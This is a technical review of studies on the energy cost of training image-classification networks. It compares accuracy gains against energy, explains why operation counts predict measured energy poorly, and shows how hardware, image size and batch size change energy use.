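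Even so, MobileNet V2's scores varied about 15 times as much as VGG-16's. A MobileNet V2 run one standard deviation below the average would score about 0.955, so one benefit of VGG-16's extra energy is a more predictable result. A developer could instead train MobileNet V2 several times and keep the best network. On the desktop, five runs would use about as much energy as one run of VGG-16, if all the runs were equally long. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of five would average about 0.987, close to VGG-16's score.

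That calculation may overstate the gain from choosing the best of five networks. In the earlier version, MobileNet V2's server scores were far from normally distributed, with a Shapiro–Wilk statistic of 0.49, compared with nearly 1 for a normal sample. A few bad runs among otherwise similar scores would produce such a result, and the best of five would then be little better than a typical run. The developer would also need separate labelled pictures to choose the best network, because choosing on the test set would inflate the reported score.

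Del Rey and colleagues also plotted the F1 and total energy of every run and marked the Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run improves on in one measure without doing worse in the other. Nearly half of the runs on the front were MobileNet V2, and none were NASNet Mobile. For every NASNet Mobile run, therefore, some other run was better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Those better runs were probably MobileNet V2 runs with above-average F1 scores.

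This supports choosing MobileNet V2 over NASNet Mobile for this task. On the server, NASNet Mobile and Xception both used 0.34 joules per image and had the same rounded F1. The front is weaker evidence for choosing MobileNet V2 over VGG-16. The run with the lowest energy is always on a Pareto front, and so is the run with the highest score, however much energy it used. The front also consists of individual runs, some of them lucky, and a developer who trains once can expect only an average run. A front drawn from each network's mean energy and mean score would be a better guide.

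### Ten images per class

*Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* compares seven networks on a task that looks much harder. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo trained each network once on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, for 40 epochs with the same settings. They measured GPU energy, and they measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures.

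| Network | Training energy (kWh) | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.137 | 94.82% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.287 | 95.95% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.457 | 97.15% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.611 | 96.91% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.833 | 41.49% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2.579 | 96.06% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.026 | 29.65% |

In these results, extra energy helps only up to a point. EfficientNet-B0 used 3.3 times as much energy as MobileNetV3-Small and made 45% fewer errors. ConvNeXt-Tiny used 5.6 times as much energy as EfficientNet-B0 but made more errors. EfficientNet-B1 finished 0.24 points behind B0, though another run might reverse their order.

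The accuracy figures are hard to believe for networks trained on ten pictures per class. Tan and Le, who introduced EfficientNet in 2019, reported a top-5 accuracy of about 93% for B0 after training on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. Here the same network reached 97.15%, with fewer than half as many errors, after training on less than 1% of those pictures. That result is not plausible for a network that started from random weights.

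Cortes and colleagues attribute the two ViTs' low scores to a known weakness. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a ViT usually needs a great deal of data to learn this. That could explain why the ViTs scored badly, but not why the convolutional networks scored so well.

Unequal pretraining would explain the gap between the two groups. If the convolutional networks started from weights trained on all of ImageNet, and the ViTs started from random weights, the convolutional networks would have been trained to recognize the 1,000 classes before the experiment began. The description of the method doesn't mention pretrained weights. Cortes and colleagues list pretraining as future work, which suggests that they thought they were training from scratch. Many software libraries can load pretrained weights with a single setting, so it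 would be easy to load them by accident.

Pretraining alone would not lift EfficientNet-B0 above its own published score. That would probably take a second problem, such as testing the network on pictures it had already seen in pretraining. Or all seven networks may have been pretrained, and a learning rate of 0.001, which is high for fine-tuning a ViT, may have destroyed what the ViTs had learned. The published details are not enough to choose between these explanations.

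The energy readings are less doubtful, because a training step takes about the same energy whatever weights the network starts from. If the networks were pretrained, though, the readings leave out most of the energy used to reach the scores. Each network was trained on 400,000 images, counting repeats, and a single pass through the full ImageNet training set takes 3.2 times as many. The comparison therefore records how much energy the seven networks use, but it can't show how much that energy improves accuracy.

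### Smaller experiments

In *Towards an Energy Consumption Index for Deep Learning Models*, Aquino-Brítez, García-Sánchez and colleagues trained six networks for about 20 minutes each on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, and repeated each experiment 15 times. Because the training times were nearly equal, the networks used similar amounts of energy, so the experiment mostly compared how much each one learned from that energy.

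On one of the two graphics cards, ConvNeXt-T, the newest network, had the lowest ratio of Cohen's kappa to energy of the six. It used 0.115 kWh, slightly less than EfficientNet-B3 and Swin-T, so its kappa must have been lower than theirs. ResNet18, a 2015 design with 11 million parameters, and AlexNet, from 2012, had the best ratios. These results are most useful to someone who can train for only 20 minutes. A large network usually completes fewer epochs in that time, and one that learns slowly at first might overtake the others in a longer run.

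Two older studies used simpler tasks. In *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training*, Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023) built small networks from basic layers and trained them on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes). They found that energy use rose steadily as the networks became more complex, while the gains in accuracy shrank, and concluded that developers could halve the training energy by using simpler networks. Yarally's 2022 thesis, *Green AI*, describes the same pattern, with increases in energy of up to 95% for marginal gains in accuracy.

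Yarally and colleagues trained each configuration eight times and recorded the highest accuracy and the average energy. A developer who wants the best of eight runs has to use the energy of all eight, so this method makes networks with erratic scores look better than they are. They also subtracted the energy that the graphics card would have used while idle, which favours networks that train slowly. Neither choice casts much doubt on the general pattern of diminishing returns, but the exact savings could differ in ordinary use.

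*Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures* (Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) compared VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. ResNet-50 used roughly twice as much energy as VGG16 and had a lower F1 score every time. On MNIST it scored about 0.89, against 0.94 to 0.95 for VGG16. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 0.10 and 0.30, against about 0.62 for VGG16.

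A score of 0.10 on ten equally common classes is no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues noticed that the accuracy in that case never changed during training and suspected a software malfunction. The other scores were also low for these tasks. Yarally and colleagues point out that most networks can classify nearly every MNIST digit correctly. Judging by the parameter counts, Xu and colleagues trained only new layers on top of frozen pretrained ones, and features learned from large photographs may not suit tiny pictures. Like the chessboard runs, these results show that ResNet-50 can do badly under settings that nobody chose for it.

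Comparing VGG16 with VGG19 is a fairer test of size, because the designs differ mainly in depth. VGG19's three extra layers did not improve accuracy on either dataset. The energy readings were too noisy to determine how those layers affected energy use. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 used about 15% less energy than VGG16 in two data centres and 12% more in a third, although the hardware was nominally the same.

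### Harder tasks

Larger networks gained much more in *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (2025), which covers a range of classifiers trained for 100 epochs. Most reached between 87% and 91% accuracy. MobileNet reached 81%, EfficientNet 83%, and LeNet, a very small network from the 1990s, about 68%. Moving up from MobileNet to one of the networks in the 87% to 91% range therefore cut the error rate from 19% to between 9% and 13%, which removed about a third to a half of the errors.

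VGG and ResNet were about as accurate as DenseNet and DPN, two more elaborate designs, and used only a fraction of the energy. A developer who switched from MobileNet to VGG would have gained at least 6 points, but switching again to DPN would have used much more energy for about the same score. Whether a larger network is worth its energy therefore depends on which networks are compared.

MobileNet trailed VGG by only one or two points on the chessboard squares. The gap is probably small mainly because telling an empty square from an occupied one takes less detail than telling many kinds of object apart. Pretraining may also have narrowed it, because all of del Rey's networks had already learned general features from other pictures, and such features help a small network learn a new task from limited data.

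Fine-grained recognition, which means telling apart very similar classes such as dog breeds, is a harder test. *A Large-Scale Study on the Accuracy vs Cost Trade-offs* (2026) compares nine pretrained networks across 17 such datasets and finds that higher accuracy generally comes with higher computational cost, measured as training time and inference speed. Training time is only a rough substitute for energy, because one network can draw much more power than another.

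The study also rescales its results so that the worst value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaling turns accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92% into 0, 0.5 and 1, and it does the same to accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%. This lets the researchers combine measures with different units. The general pattern is good evidence that larger networks gain something on fine-grained pictures, but the rescaled results don't show how many points they gain for each extra hour of training, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

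Medical images vary too much to be treated as one category. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) reports AUROC on eight medical datasets for classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The scores ranged from 0.879 on breast images to 0.999 on blood cells, so a larger network could add at most 0.121 on the breast images and 0.001 on the blood cells.

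That study compares sources of pretraining data, not network sizes, so it can't show how much of the remaining possible improvement a larger network would achieve. It does show that the choice of pretraining data can change a score by more than the gap between MobileNet V2 and VGG-16 on the chessboard. Pretraining on blood cells instead of ImageNet lowered the score on skin images from 0.981 to 0.935 but raised the score on breast images from 0.879 to 0.895. A developer with a weak score on an unusual kind of picture might do better to try different pretraining data before using more energy to train a larger network.

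### When the gain is small

A developer can put a limit on the possible gain before training a large network. If a small network has an F1 of F, no other network can add more than 100 × (1 − F) points. Dividing the extra energy ΔE by that number gives the lowest possible energy per point:

energy per point ≥ ΔE / (100 × (1 − F))

On del Rey's server, VGG-16 used 0.25 joules per image more than MobileNet V2, which had an F1 score of 0.97. VGG-16 could improve on that score by at most three points, so each point takes at least 0.08 joules per image. If MobileNet V2 had scored 0.81, the minimum would be about 0.013 joules. The real figure is always higher because some images are ambiguous or mislabelled, and no network classifies them all correctly.

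A larger network is likely to raise F1 only slightly when a pretrained small network already scores in the high nineties, as on the chessboard, when the developer already uses a mid-sized network that matches larger ones, as VGG and ResNet matched DPN, or when there is too little data to train a large network well. A gain of several points is realistic when the small network misclassifies at least a tenth of the pictures and the larger one has suitable pretraining or plenty of data. Even then, the developer should tune both networks before comparing them, since poor settings probably lowered ResNet-50's F1 on the chessboard by more than any change of size could have raised it.

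## How well operation counts predict measured energy

A developer can work out a network's operation count (FLOPs) from its layout, without buying a graphics card or training anything. Many researchers therefore report this count instead of measured energy, and *Green AI* recommended it because it doesn't depend on the hardware. In published measurements, the count usually shows which of two networks uses more energy when one needs at least ten times the operations of the other. It is much worse at showing how large the difference is, and two networks with nearly equal counts have differed threefold in energy.

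### Arithmetic, memory and waiting

A simple formula for the energy a graphics card uses is:

energy ≈ energy per operation × operations + energy per byte × bytes moved + baseline power × time

An operation count covers only the first term. The last term is the power a graphics card draws even when idle. In the earlier version of their study, del Rey and colleagues found that their server drew an average of 149 watts while training MobileNet V2, although its graphics card was doing work only 23% of the time.

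The middle term depends on memory traffic. A graphics card keeps most of its data in a large main memory, which its arithmetic units can access only at a limited rate, called the bandwidth. A layer typically reads its input from main memory, computes, and writes its output back. If it does little arithmetic on each number it reads, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

Engineers describe this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses it to set an upper limit on speed:

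operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

The two limits are equal at the ridge point, which is the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026) calculates a ridge point of 9.75 operations per byte for Nvidia's A100, which can do 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations and move 2 trillion bytes per second. A layer with an intensity of 2 operations per byte can reach at most 4 trillion operations per second on this card, about a fifth of the peak. Layers below the ridge point are called memory-bound, and layers above it are called compute-bound.

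The ridge point differs between chips, so the same layer can be compute-bound on one card and memory-bound on another, even if the second card has the higher peak speed. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small accelerators, describes a similar threshold for energy. This energy balance point is the intensity at which a program uses as much energy moving data as doing arithmetic. Below it, removing operations saves little energy unless the change also reduces memory traffic.

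### Depthwise convolutions

Xception, MobileNet and EfficientNet use depthwise separable convolutions, which save arithmetic by splitting an ordinary convolution into a depthwise step and a pointwise (1 × 1) step. The table compares arithmetic with memory traffic for 64 input and 64 output channels, assuming each number takes 4 bytes and each step reads its inputs and writes its outputs once. It leaves out the weights, which the card can reuse at every position.

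| Step | Operations per position | Bytes per position | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3 × 3 convolution | 73,728 | 512 | 144 |
| Depthwise 3 × 3 | 1,152 | 512 | 2.25 |
| Pointwise 1 × 1 | 8,192 | 512 | 16 |

The separable version does less arithmetic but moves twice as many bytes, because the card writes out the result of the depthwise step and reads it back in for the pointwise step. How much time the separable version saves depends on the chip. Nvidia's P100, a data-centre card from 2016, can do 10.6 trillion operations and move 732 billion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 14.5 operations per byte. At the roofline limit, the separable version would run 4.7 times as fast as the ordinary one on this card, but only 1.4 times as fast on a chip with the same bandwidth and a ridge point of 50.

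A ridge point of 50 is realistic for newer hardware. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation* (2026) uses roughly that figure to analyse a layer built from depthwise convolutions. The layer's standard implementation performs about 1.63 operations per byte, so it can reach only about 3% of the chip's peak speed. Faster arithmetic would barely help, so the paper instead combines several steps into one program that reads the input once and keeps the intermediate results on the chip.

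### Layers with equal counts

The clearest tests compare single layers that need the same number of operations. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, timed several layers with 1 × 1 filters, each needing 327.68 million FLOPs, on a Quadro T2000 laptop graphics card and averaged 2,000 runs of each.

| Image size | Channels in and out | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) |
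|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 12,800 and 12,800 | 163.8 | 6.392 |
| 1 × 2 | 6,400 and 12,800 | 81.9 | 3.224 |
| 2 × 2 | 6,400 and 6,400 | 41.0 | 1.626 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,200 and 3,200 | 10.2 | 0.454 |

The slowest layer took 14 times as long as the fastest. Asperti and colleagues attribute this to parallelism, because a graphics card can easily work on many positions of an image at once but gains less when the same work is spread over channels or larger filters.

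The layer sizes suggest that memory traffic is a simpler explanation for these four results. At 4 bytes per weight, the slowest layer has 655 million bytes of weights, and reading them in 6.392 milliseconds requires about 103 billion bytes per second. The same calculation gives 102, 101 and 90 billion for the other three. These rates are fairly close to the card's maximum of 128 billion, so the card probably spent nearly all its time reading weights. In training, the images in a batch share each reading of the weights, so this effect should be much smaller.

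Asperti and colleagues also proposed a corrected count, α-FLOPs, which multiplies the ordinary count by a factor that depends on the image size and on constants fitted to each graphics card. The corrected count predicted their own timings well.

Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, a far more powerful card. Layers with equal operation counts still took unequal times. The corrected count predicted times closely in the experiment from the table above, but its predictions were far off in most others, usually too short. The original paper did not include the code for timing and fitting, so they had to guess several settings, which may explain some of the failure.

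Barba Roque and Cruz's finer measurements are more informative than the failed correction. They tested every layer size in the range, while the original study had tested only about 30 sizes of each layer. Time often rose in jumps, such as the one from 256 to 257 output channels, where the extra channel adds only 0.4% more arithmetic. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than their neighbours. In one series with very large filters, layers with 150 channels ran faster than layers with 100, despite needing more than twice as many operations.

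The likely causes are hardware and software details that don't affect the operation count. A slightly larger layer may no longer fit in the card's cache (a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units), or Nvidia's software may switch to a different convolution method. A formula based on the count would need a separate correction for each card and software version, and Barba Roque and Cruz doubt that any formula could cover all the special cases.

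### The quality of the code

Two kernels (programs that run on a graphics card) can do the same arithmetic at very different speeds. *CUDA Kernel Optimization and Counter-Free Performance Analysis for Depthwise Convolution* (Babak and Schaller, 2026) compares four kernels for one depthwise convolution on a P100. The layer comes from a model that predicts how much energy buildings use, and it processes sequences rather than images. The simplest kernel took 133.47 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass, and the fastest took 40.99.

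The difference came from how the kernels used memory. The simplest kernel repeatedly fetched the same inputs from main memory, because neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping inputs. The best one copied them into fast on-chip memory and reused them there. All four versions were still memory-bound, and Babak and Schaller estimate that even the best used only about 16% of the available bandwidth. Ordinary code for depthwise convolutions can therefore perform far below the roofline limit.

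The timings also show a problem with estimating training from forward operations. The backward pass needs twice as many operations as the forward pass, but it took 2.9 times as long with the best kernel and 3.5 times as long with the simplest. Computing the gradient for the weights was the slowest part because the card must add up contributions from every example in the batch.

Speeding up a layer speeds up the whole run by a smaller factor, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. The best kernel was 3.3 times as fast as the simplest, but it shortened an epoch by only 22%. These experiments, like those on layers with equal counts, measured time rather than energy. Energy isn't necessarily proportional to time, because a card draws different amounts of power in different programs.

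### Seven networks on two P100s

*Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* also gives running times and operation counts for the seven networks that Cortes and colleagues trained on ten pictures per class. The mean power in the table is energy divided by time. It must cover both cards, since 333 watts is more than a single P100 is built to draw. The last column is energy divided by the estimated number of training operations, taken as three times the forward operations for 400,000 images (40 epochs of 10,000). A nanojoule is a billionth of a joule.

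| Network | GFLOPs per image | Energy (kWh) | Time (s) | Mean power (W) | Nanojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.113 | 0.137 | 3,847 | 128 | 3.64 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.433 | 0.287 | 5,584 | 185 | 1.99 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.772 | 0.457 | 7,858 | 209 | 1.78 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.139 | 0.611 | 10,640 | 207 | 1.61 |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.727 | 0.833 | 9,935 | 302 | 0.29 |
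| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.911 | 2.579 | 38,304 | 242 | 0.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.701 | 3.026 | 32,680 | 333 | 0.27 |

Ranking the classifiers by operation count gives the same order as ranking them by measured energy. The Pearson correlation between the two is 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. Cortes and colleagues call the count "a robust yet imperfect predictor".

A correlation of 0.85 still allows large errors. The straight line that best fits the seven points predicts 0.51 kWh for MobileNetV3-Small, nearly four times its measured energy. For ConvNeXt-Tiny it predicts 1.23 kWh, less than half the measured energy. With only seven networks, the correlation also depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. When operation counts differ 300-fold across networks, they will usually show some correlation with energy, even if they are little help in comparing two similar networks.

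Energy also grew much more slowly than operation count. ViT-B/16 needs 298 times as many operations as MobileNetV3-Small but used only 22 times as much energy, so MobileNetV3-Small used about 13 times as much energy per operation. Scaling down ViT-B/16's measured energy in proportion to operations would give an estimate of 0.010 kWh for MobileNetV3-Small, which actually used 0.137 kWh.

The absolute energies per operation are uncertain because Cortes and colleagues don't say how often they tested the networks during training. If they ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures through each network after every epoch, and the energy readings included those passes, the cards did about 2.7 times as much arithmetic as the table assumes. MobileNetV3-Small would then have used 1.4 nanojoules per operation and ViT-B/16 about 0.10. The 13-fold ratio would not change, because the correction is the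 same for every network.

MobileNetV3-Small probably used so much energy per operation because the cards were mostly idle but still drew 128 watts on average. Two P100s can do 21.2 trillion operations per second, and this network's run reached less than 0.5% of that, with or without the extra validation passes. ViT-B/16 reached between 6% and 16%. The cards finish a small network's arithmetic quickly, then sit idle while the computer loads and resizes the next photographs or starts the next of many short kernels.

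### Lower power, longer run

The operation counts of ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/32 differ by only 2%, yet ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy. Its mean power was 20% lower, which on its own would suggest that it used less energy, but it trained for 3.86 times as long (0.80 × 3.86 ≈ 3.1).

The energy used to load pictures can't explain this gap. It should be similar for every network, so it can't exceed the 0.137 kWh that MobileNetV3-Small used in its whole run. Subtracting 0.137 kWh from both networks' totals still leaves 2.442 and 0.696 kWh, a ratio of 3.5.

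Cortes and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's slow training to its 7 × 7 depthwise convolutions, which do little arithmetic for each byte they move. These layers also do very little of the network's total arithmetic. In the 384-channel blocks, which are half of ConvNeXt-Tiny's blocks, the depthwise layer takes 49 MACs per value, while the two pointwise layers together take 3,072. If the depthwise convolutions caused most of the delay, less than 2% of the arithmetic in those blocks took up most of the training time.

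Memory traffic elsewhere in the network could also have contributed. Every block in both networks has a layer that temporarily makes the data four times as wide. Across all blocks, these layers produce about 8.6 million values per image in ConvNeXt-Tiny and 1.8 million in ViT-B/32. The card has to write each value to memory and read it back in both the forward and backward passes.

The quality of the GPU kernels may matter as much as the amount of data they move. A 7 × 7 depthwise convolution does 98 operations for each value it reads and writes, or about 12 operations per byte, which is just below the P100's ridge point. With ideal code, it would run at about 85% of the card's peak speed. Babak and Schaller's results suggest that actual code on this card can be many times slower. Per-layer timings would show whether the depthwise layers were responsible, but Cortes and colleagues report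 only totals.

They also suggest that the penalty on the P100 is an upper limit for newer cards, because the P100 has less memory bandwidth. This doesn't follow from the roofline model, in which the penalty depends on bandwidth relative to arithmetic speed. The ridge point falls from 14.5 on the P100 to 9.75 on the A100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but the chip in the wavelet study has a ridge point near 50. On a card like that, depthwise convolutions would be further behind dense ones, though better kernels might offset this. Cortes and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues' finding that ConvNeXt-Tiny trained at about 60% of the speed of ResNet-50 on an A100, with a similar operation count. That is a much smaller penalty than on the P100, though the comparison is with a different network.

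ConvNeXt-Tiny needs about a quarter as many operations as ViT-B/16 but used 85% as much energy. Cortes and colleagues attribute the ViTs' efficiency to attention, which consists of dense matrix products that graphics cards handle well. But most of a ViT's arithmetic is in ordinary dense layers that process each patch separately. Counting only the layers with weights gives 33.70 GFLOPs for ViT-B/16, which matches the figure in the table, so the published count seems to leave out the products between patches. Including them would add about 4% to the count.

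### Five networks on a desktop and a server

Del Rey and colleagues tested how well operation counts predict energy use on two machines, with many repeated runs. On the desktop, models with more operations used more energy per image. VGG-16 needs 53 times as many operations as MobileNet V2, but it used only about 5 times as much energy on the desktop and 2.8 times as much on the server.

On the server too, models that need more operations did not always use more energy. ResNet-50 used less energy than NASNet Mobile, although it needs almost seven times as many operations. Xception needs eight times as many as NASNet Mobile, but the two used the same energy per image, and del Rey and colleagues found no significant difference between them in up to 30 runs of each.

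NASNet Mobile was also slow, taking longer per image on the server than VGG-16 in the earlier version of the study, even though VGG-16 needs 28 times as many operations. NASNet Mobile is built from many small separable convolutions, which probably left most of the server's powerful card idle. It used about 25 times as much energy per operation as VGG-16, assuming both networks split their training similarly between the frozen and full stages.

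As in the P100 results, Del Rey and colleagues explain the tie between Xception and NASNet Mobile by differences in power and time that cancelled out. Xception processed images faster but kept the GPU busier. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because the difference in processing time between the two networks was not statistically significant.

The earlier version also reports a strong rank correlation, between 0.70 and 0.89, between operations and energy on the server. A rank correlation compares only the order of the networks, not the size of the gaps between them. Del Rey and colleagues nevertheless rejected FLOPs as a substitute for measured energy because the relationship wasn't linear and runs with the same operation count varied widely in energy.

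These two findings are compatible. The five networks form ten pairs, and on the server the operation count orders eight of them correctly by measured energy. The other two pairs both include NASNet Mobile. Ranking the five medians gives a correlation of about 0.82, which is within the published range. The correlation is high mainly because MobileNet V2 ranks lowest and VGG-16 highest in both operation count and energy, and it hides the ordering errors among the networks in between.

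The P100 results fit the same account. Operation counts put every pair of networks there in the right order by energy, but ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-Tiny have such similar counts that their order could easily have been reversed. Across both studies, whenever two networks differed more than about eightfold in operations, the one with more operations used more energy, though twelve networks are too few to make this a firm rule. Even when the order is right, operation counts can be a poor guide to the size of the energy difference. NASNet Mobile and VGG-16 differ 28-fold in operations but only about 15% in energy on the server.

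Earlier and broader measurements fit this pattern. Tripp and colleagues (2024) found that energy also depends on a network's shape and on how well its data fit into the processor's caches, neither of which is captured by operation or parameter counts. Del Rey and colleagues note that Tripp's team also found that background programs and the hardware's power management change the readings.

### What the count is still good for

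Operation counts predict measured energy better within one family of networks than across families, because members of a family use the same kinds of layers. In the P100 results, ViT-B/16 needs 3.9 times as many operations as ViT-B/32 and used 3.6 times as much energy. For the two EfficientNets, the ratios are 1.5 for operations and 1.3 for energy. The two MobileNets fit less well, with ratios of 3.8 and 2.1, probably because so much of their energy was used during waiting.

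Operation counts can also predict energy across designs when most of the work is dense arithmetic that keeps the graphics card busy. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) fitted a formula based on FLOPs to the energy that image generators use, and the formula carried over between two very different architectures and between two graphics cards, the A100 and the A6000. Image generators are much larger than most classifiers and repeat the same heavy computation many times for each picture, so fixed overhead and waiting probably account for a small part of their energy use. They probably account for a much larger part of MobileNet's.

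*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found that, for language models that work on program code, operation counts correlated with inference energy when detecting security flaws but not when finding duplicated code. One reason is that the researchers counted operations for the longest possible input, while many actual inputs were shorter. This is mostly not a problem for image classifiers, because developers resize all pictures to the same dimensions.

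The same paper recommends running time as a better substitute for measured energy. The P100 results support this, with a correlation of 0.97 between time and energy, compared with 0.85 between operations and energy. Time varied tenfold between the seven networks and mean power only 2.6-fold, so time determined most of the differences in energy. A longer running time does not always mean higher energy use, however, as ConvNeXt-Tiny ran longer than ViT-B/16 but used less energy. Anyone who can time a training run on a modern Nvidia card can usually read the card's power too, so there is little reason to measure only time.

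Memory use is also an unreliable predictor of energy. *CARB* (2026) measured the energy of convolutional networks during inference while changing one design choice at a time. In one family, going from the narrowest to the widest network multiplied memory use by 14.8 and energy by 7.3. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed memory use by a factor of 1.7 but energy by a factor of only 1.1.

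CARB also roughly estimates arithmetic intensity by dividing a network's FLOPs by the memory that its parameters and intermediate results occupy. A developer can calculate this from the network's layout before training. If the value is low, the network may use more energy than its operation count suggests. The estimate doesn't account for badly written kernels, and it assumes that the card moves each byte of occupied memory only once.

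An operation count is most useful when nobody can measure energy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the count doesn't depend on the hardware, follows from a model's structure and needs no instruments from the manufacturer. A researcher can therefore compare networks from 2012 and 2026, or rule out a design that needs a thousand times the available computation. Converting the count to joules requires assuming how efficiently the hardware will run, and that assumption can easily be wrong by a factor of ten for a small network.

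Dividing the operation count by the measured running time shows how fast a run performed its arithmetic. That speed as a fraction of the card's peak is the model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. MobileNetV3-Small reached 0.5% at best. A developer who sees a figure that low can look for slow data loading or inefficient kernels before switching to a smaller network. If the cards are mostly waiting, a network with half the operations may use almost as much energy.

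## How hardware and training settings change the energy used

MobileNet V2 used 44% less energy per image on a desktop computer than on a server with a more powerful graphics card, while VGG-16 used slightly more. From results like these, del Rey and colleagues conclude that energy efficiency depends on the pairing of network and machine. Image size, a training setting, changed energy use in their experiments almost as much as the choice of network did.

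### The same networks on two machines

The desktop had an Nvidia RTX 3070 with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the server had an RTX 3090 with 24. Both cards are from the same generation, but the 3090 has about 1.8 times as many cores. The table shows three of the five networks, including VGG-16, the only one that used less energy on the server. The desktop figures are approximate because they come from differences reported in the two versions of the study.

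| Network | Desktop (joules per image) | Server (joules per image) | Change on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 77% more |
| NASNet Mobile | 0.19 | 0.34 | about 80% more |
| VGG-16 | 0.41 | 0.39 | about 5% less |

How much energy a smaller network saves depends on the machine. Replacing VGG-16 with NASNet Mobile would save about 55% on the desktop but only 13% on the server. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction.

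The choice of network accounted for 85.1% of the variation in energy per image, the machine for 8.3%, and the interaction between the two for only 6.5%. Del Rey and colleagues still stress the interaction because it determines which machine suits which network. Without it, the same machine would be best for all five networks. The large share for architecture is also of little use to a developer who has already settled on MobileNet V2 and has only the machine left to choose.

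The machine would have explained more of the variation in energy use if the five networks had been closer in size. In a second analysis, which added GPU usage as a predictor, network and machine each accounted for about 37% of the variation and usage for about 22%. The machine explains little of the variation when the cards are similar. In *Towards an Energy Consumption Index for Deep Learning Models*, most of the six networks used only about 5% more energy on a TITAN Xp than on a GTX 1080 Ti.

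### Idle capacity

Del Rey and colleagues think small networks leave much of a large GPU idle, and GPU usage figures support this. During MobileNet V2 training, the desktop's GPU was busy 56% of the time, compared with 23% on the server, which still drew 149 watts. The old GTX 750 Ti in their third machine was busy 94% of the time and drew 28 watts while training the same network. It was much slower than the server but used 32% less energy per image.

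Unused cores can't be the whole explanation, because MobileNet V2 also trained more slowly on the server than on the RTX 3070 desktop, and unused cores alone shouldn't have made the server slower. The server probably didn't supply images to its card fast enough. It had 16 gigabytes of main memory, while the desktop had 32 gigabytes of faster memory, and their processors and disks may also have differed. Because the experiment compares two whole computers, it can't show how much of the gap comes from the cards.

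Del Rey and colleagues tested main memory separately by training another network, Inception V3, on the server with 8, 16, 24 and 32 gigabytes. Energy per image fell as memory rose from 8 to 24 gigabytes, but going to 32 brought no significant further saving. Memory accounted for 63% of the variation in energy, but that variation was small, and Del Rey and colleagues called the gains minimal in the earlier version of the study. Too little memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of MobileNet V2's 77% increase.

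Slow storage can have a much larger effect. When López-Rauhut and colleagues moved their training images from a solid-state drive to a mechanical hard disk, the server processed 65% fewer images per joule. Storing the images in a format that the disk could read in sequence almost eliminated this loss. By contrast, seven processors released between 2014 and 2020 gave similar results. The researchers trained ViT-B/16, which needs far more arithmetic per image than MobileNet V2. A lighter network processes images faster, so a slow disk or processor would probably limit it sooner.

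The desktop and server figures also leave out the processor, which accounted for 14–22% of the energy CodeCarbon recorded in *Towards an Energy Consumption Index for Deep Learning Models*. The difference in total electricity drawn from the wall by del Rey's two machines could therefore be larger or smaller than their figures suggest.

### Image size and batch size

To test training settings, del Rey and colleagues trained Inception V3 on the desktop with three image sizes (75, 128 and 224 pixels per side) and three batch sizes (32, 64 and 256). They ran each of the nine combinations 30 times on each of two datasets, one of objects and one of dog breeds. They trained only the new top layers of the pretrained network, so the exact ratios may differ when the whole network is trained.

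Training on images of 224 × 224 pixels took nearly four times as much energy as training on images of 75 × 75 pixels. The larger images contain almost nine times as many pixels, so energy rose much less than the amount of arithmetic, probably because some work takes the same time at any image size. Image size accounted for 94.7% of the variation in energy, batch size for 3.4% and the dataset for 0.2%.

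Resolution can therefore affect energy use about as much as architecture, since VGG-16 used about five times as much energy as MobileNet V2 on the same desktop. A developer might save a similar amount by keeping the network and shrinking the images, but the smaller images could lose the details that distinguish two breeds of dog. Del Rey and colleagues give no F1 scores for the different image sizes, so their experiment shows how much energy smaller images save but not how they affect accuracy. A recommendation to use smaller images would need to include the F1 score at each size.

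Using smaller images would sometimes lose no detail. The chess pictures were only 50 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 128 pixels, the size used to count operations, would add computation without adding detail.

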